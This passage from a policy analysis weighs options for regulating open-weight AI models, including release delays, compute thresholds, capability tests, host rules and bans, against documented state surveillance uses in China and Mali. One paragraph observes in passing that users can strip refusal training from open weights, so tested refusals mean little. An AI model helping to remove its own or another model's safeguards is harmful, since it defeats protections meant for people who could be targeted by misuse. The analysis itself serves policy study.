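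If open-weight models trail closed ones by six months and a law delayed their release by another six, an ability that closed models reached in December 2025 would become downloadable in December 2026 instead of June 2026. The delay would help if defenders used it to prepare, but it wouldn't stop a group that started in 2027 from downloading the model.

Thresholds based on size or computing power would miss the models in the Chinese police case. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for every active parameter and every token of training text. DeepSeek trained the base model of R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with about 37 billion parameters active at a time:

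6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is a third of the EU's threshold and about 3% of China's. Turning the base model into R1 took further training, but not nearly enough to reach the Chinese threshold. YOLOv8, the image-recognition model on the same list, is thousands of times smaller than R1.

A threshold based on tested abilities would match the danger better. Amodei wants tests for hacking, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether a model reliably does what its developers intend. But a model that can only write decrees and sort files would probably pass all three. Testers could add scenarios about seizing power, but a good score for refusing would mean little once users could remove the refusals.

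Whoever sets and applies a threshold could abuse it. The Associated Press reports in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that CAISI, which has since been renamed, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A president with influence over the tests could approve a friendly company's model and hold back a rival's. An independent tester that published its reasons would be harder to misuse. American courts might also limit licensing on free-speech grounds. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections.

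Rules for companies that host open-weight models could cover a lot of use without limiting the publication of weights. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that 60% of the tokens in American requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, went to open-weight models in August. Requiring the hosts of these models to take the same precautions as OpenAI or Anthropic would restore some protection against people who can't run the models on their own machines. It wouldn't help with models run on private servers, which OpenRouter's figures don't include.

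Governments can also put duties on data centres. An American rule issued on 15 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips rented in other countries (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The rule may slow the training of new Chinese models, but a security agency that runs a finished model on its own server doesn't need to rent chips.

The table applies these options to the two clearest documented uses. Anthropic doesn't name the models in Mali, so those answers are less certain.

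| Option | Police programme in China | Surveillance platform in Mali | Where it could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | No change | Probably no change | Repairing software before attackers get the model |
| Six-month delay | No change, because R1 would still have been available by July 2025 | Probably no change | Preparing defences against a new ability |
| Size or compute thresholds | No change, because the models were too small | Probably no change | The very largest models |
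| Tests for dangerous abilities | Probably no change | Probably no change | Advanced hacking and biological weapons |
| Rules for hosts and distributors | No change, because the models ran locally | No change to the running platform | Small groups that rent access |
| Worldwide ban before 2023 | Little change, because the state could order a Chinese company to supply a model | Possibly a large change | States that can't build their own models |

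The Malian agency is the only documented user that an early and complete ban might have stopped. It couldn't have trained a language model itself, so it would have needed a foreign supplier to install one, and that supplier could have refused, demanded conditions or talked to a journalist. But such a ban would have needed China's support before most governments had thought about the subject, and it would have denied private models to everyone in Mali whom the agency watches. A ban now would leave the agency with the models it already has.
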